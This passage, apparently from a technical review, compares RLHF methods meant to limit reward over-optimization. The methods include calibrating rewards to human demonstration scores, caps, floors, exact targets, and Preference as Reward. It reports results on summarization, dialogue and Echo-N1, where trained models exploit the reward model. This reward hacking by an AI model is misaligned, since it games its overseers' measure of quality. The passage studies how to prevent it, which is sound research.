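| Cloning | 0.03 | 44 | 76% | 50% | 74% |
| Cloning, then DPO | 3.84 | 128 | 99% | 78% | 93% |
| Maximizing the reward | 5.64 | 95 | 99% | 98% | 84% |
| The same, with a KL penalty of 0.12 | 3.92 | 136 | 99% | 96% | 89% |
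| Calibration | 4.17 | 138 | 99% | 97% | 87% |
| Maximizing reward and brevity | 4.68 | 50 | 99% | 94% | 44% |
| Calibrating reward and length | 4.23 | 39 | 99% | 96% | 40% |

Maximizing the reward without any penalty did no visible harm here. The judge rated the resulting summaries at least as highly as the calibrated ones, and Rita and colleagues suggest that the reward model was good enough. Because no over-optimization occurred, the summaries can't show whether calibration protects against it.

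Summaries can match the demonstrations' score without matching their length. The calibrated summaries scored 4.17 on average and the demonstrations 4.14, but the summaries were 138 tokens long and the demonstrations 40. The calibrated summaries were even longer than the ones Alpaca wrote before training. The reward model gave long and short summaries the same score, so calibration did not favor the short ones.

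To fix this, the researchers added a second reward, the negative of the number of tokens. They calibrated each reward separately against the demonstration, put both on the same scale, and added them. The summaries shrank to 39 tokens, and their average reward stayed close to the demonstrations'. An ordinary weighted sum of reward and brevity came close to this result, but only after the researchers had tried a range of weights. DPO cannot include a length reward, so the best they could do was stop training after 200 steps, when its summaries averaged 70 tokens.

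Using a demonstration's score as the target helps when several rewards conflict, because it is often easier to collect examples of the right compromise than to find the weights that produce it. The demonstrations lay on the Pareto front, however, so the model could not improve on one of the two rewards without losing some of the other. If a model could have beaten the demonstrations on both rewards, calibration would still have trained it to match their scores.

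Some of the judge's verdicts are hard to believe. It called 74% of the cloned summaries verbose, though they averaged 44 tokens, but only 40% of the calibrated ones, which averaged 39. Rita and colleagues also add up the differences between each model's ratings and those of the demonstrations, including a rating for factual accuracy. The total is 0.30 for both calibration with the length reward and the tuned weighted sum, but 0.29 of calibration's total comes from ratings on which its summaries beat the demonstrations. The total works as a measure of imitation, but it counts improvements as errors when used to measure quality.

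### Caps, floors and exact targets

A demonstration's score gives only a guess at how high to push the reward before stopping. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) measured the stopping point instead. They trained GPT-2, a small language model, to write the next line of a conversation, with one reward for using similar words to the real reply and another for having the same intent, such as asking a question. They measured true quality with an average of several other text statistics, chosen because this average falls when either reward gets too high.

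They called the reward at which quality peaks the proxy point. The best combination of the two rewards differed from the peaks they found by maximizing each reward alone, and targets that took this into account worked better. They then compared several ways of using the targets:

| Rule | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Cap | Maximizes both rewards, but keeps each at or below its target |
| Floor | Stays as close as possible to the original model, but gets each reward up to its target |
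| Exact target | Stays as close as possible to the original model, with each reward at its target |
| Squared distance | Minimizes the squared gap between each reward and its target |

Training enforces the first three rules by adjusting the weight on each reward. The weight rises while the reward is below its floor and falls once the reward reaches it. With an exact target, the weight can become negative, which penalizes the model for exceeding the target.

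Exact targets gave the best quality at the end of training, followed closely by floors. The cap did less well, which Moskovitz and colleagues attribute to unstable training. The squared distance, which has the same form as calibration, also trailed exact targets and floors. But their version used the same two targets for every conversation and kept the weights on the two rewards fixed, so we can't tell from this result how well individual targets from demonstrations would have worked. Rita and colleagues discuss this work but didn't run any of these methods in their experiments.

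An exact target applies to the average reward, so a model that alternates between scores of 1 and 7 satisfies a target of 4. Using the squared distance from that target instead would penalize the model heavily because its scores vary so much.

In these tests, when the researchers set the targets 10% too low, quality rose faster at first but levelled off sooner, and when the targets were 10% too high, the model went past the useful range and quality fell. To find the right targets, the researchers needed access to the true measure of quality over several training runs, or repeatedly during one longer run. In practice, this would mean stopping to ask people to judge quality. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) adapts the approach to a learned reward model and uses the most cautious stopping point from several runs.

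Using demonstrations avoids this work, but the method assumes, without checking, that the demonstrator's score is close to the peak. The film reviews suggest that this target can be a little too cautious, and in summarization the model's score could rise from 4.14 to 5.64 with no sign of harm.

### Later rewards built on a reference answer

Fu and colleagues also score each answer relative to another answer, but they don't treat that answer's score as a target. Their reward, Preference as Reward (PAR), is

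$$R_{\text{PAR}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r - r_{\text{ref}})}}$$

where $r$ is the answer's score and $r_{\text{ref}}$ the score of the reference answer. This is the probability, according to the reward model, that a person would prefer the new answer to the reference. The next table compares it with calibration and with a simple ceiling, for a reference score of 4.

| Answer's score | Calibration | Ceiling at 4 | PAR |
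|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −9 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 0.50 |
| 9 | −25 | 4 | 0.99 |

Under PAR, reward always rises with score, so an exploit with the highest score still gets the highest reward. But PAR weakens the incentive to look for that exploit, because the reward curve is almost flat at high scores. Going from a score of 4 to 5 adds about 55 times as much reward as going from 9 to 10.

On Gemma2-2B, this prevented the collapse. The judge, again a language model, preferred the trained model to its starting point in 70.8% of comparisons after a correction for length, compared with 0.1% for training on the raw score. In a separate test, two of the researchers compared 200 pairs of answers by hand and preferred the trained model about as often as the judge did. Capping the raw score at a fixed value also reduced over-optimization, and lower caps worked better. This supports the idea behind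 calibration, that a model should gain little or nothing from extreme scores.

The reference answer's contribution is less clear. When Fu and colleagues compared several S-shaped curves, the versions centred on a reference score did better than the same curves without one. But a method that uses no reference, and only rescales each reward between the lowest and highest seen so far, reached 67.0%, not far behind PAR. LSC is centred on a high reference score and gives little extra reward above it, yet the model trained with it still over-optimized and ended at 47.6%, slightly worse than where it started.

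The references also came from the model before reinforcement learning, not from demonstrations, so the reward measures improvement over that starting point rather than distance from a good human answer. Fu and colleagues report that PAR mainly makes training more stable and does little to improve the best model found along the way. The benefit was smaller with GRPO, which has no value network to destabilize.

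*Echo-N1* (2025), which trains a model for emotionally sensitive conversation, is closer to learning from demonstrations because its references are high-scoring answers from a preference dataset. The reward was again the estimated probability that the model's answer beats the reference. The model began to exploit the reward model after about 3,000 samples when the reward was the raw score, and after about 4,000 when it was the comparison with the reference. The comparison only delayed the exploitation, possibly because a reward of this kind gives the strongest incentive to raise the score when the model's score is near the reference's. If the reference is a very good answer, the model's score has to rise a long way before that incentive weakens.

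These results make it more plausible that limiting the reward works, but they don't confirm the findings of Rita and colleagues. Neither study penalizes answers for scoring above the reference or tests whether a human demonstration's score is the right limit.

### Demonstrators who are worse than the model

Calibration needs a demonstration for every training prompt, so developers can't use their large collections of prompts without answers. Rita and colleagues suggest training a second model to predict what a demonstration would score. This is more realistic because the method needs only the demonstration's score, not its text, but they leave it for future work. They also suggest taking demonstrations from a stronger language model, or selecting good examples from a larger dataset, as they did with the film reviews.

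The method also inherits biases from the demonstrations, but only through the scores the reward model gives them, whereas cloning copies the demonstrator's style. If the demonstrators answered medical questions carelessly and the reward model gave those answers low scores, training would push the calibrated model toward lower scores on medical questions, even if it could do better.

The most serious limit is that a demonstration's score is a poor target for a model that already exceeds it. Before training, Alpaca's summaries scored 0.45 and the demonstrations 4.14, so matching the demonstrations was a large improvement. If a model already scored 6, the same demonstrations would reward it for getting worse. Capping the reward at the demonstration's score would avoid this, because higher scores would earn nothing extra but would not be penalized. However, the cap would also stop penalizing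 exploits that score above the demonstration, so training would not push a model away from an exploit it had already found.
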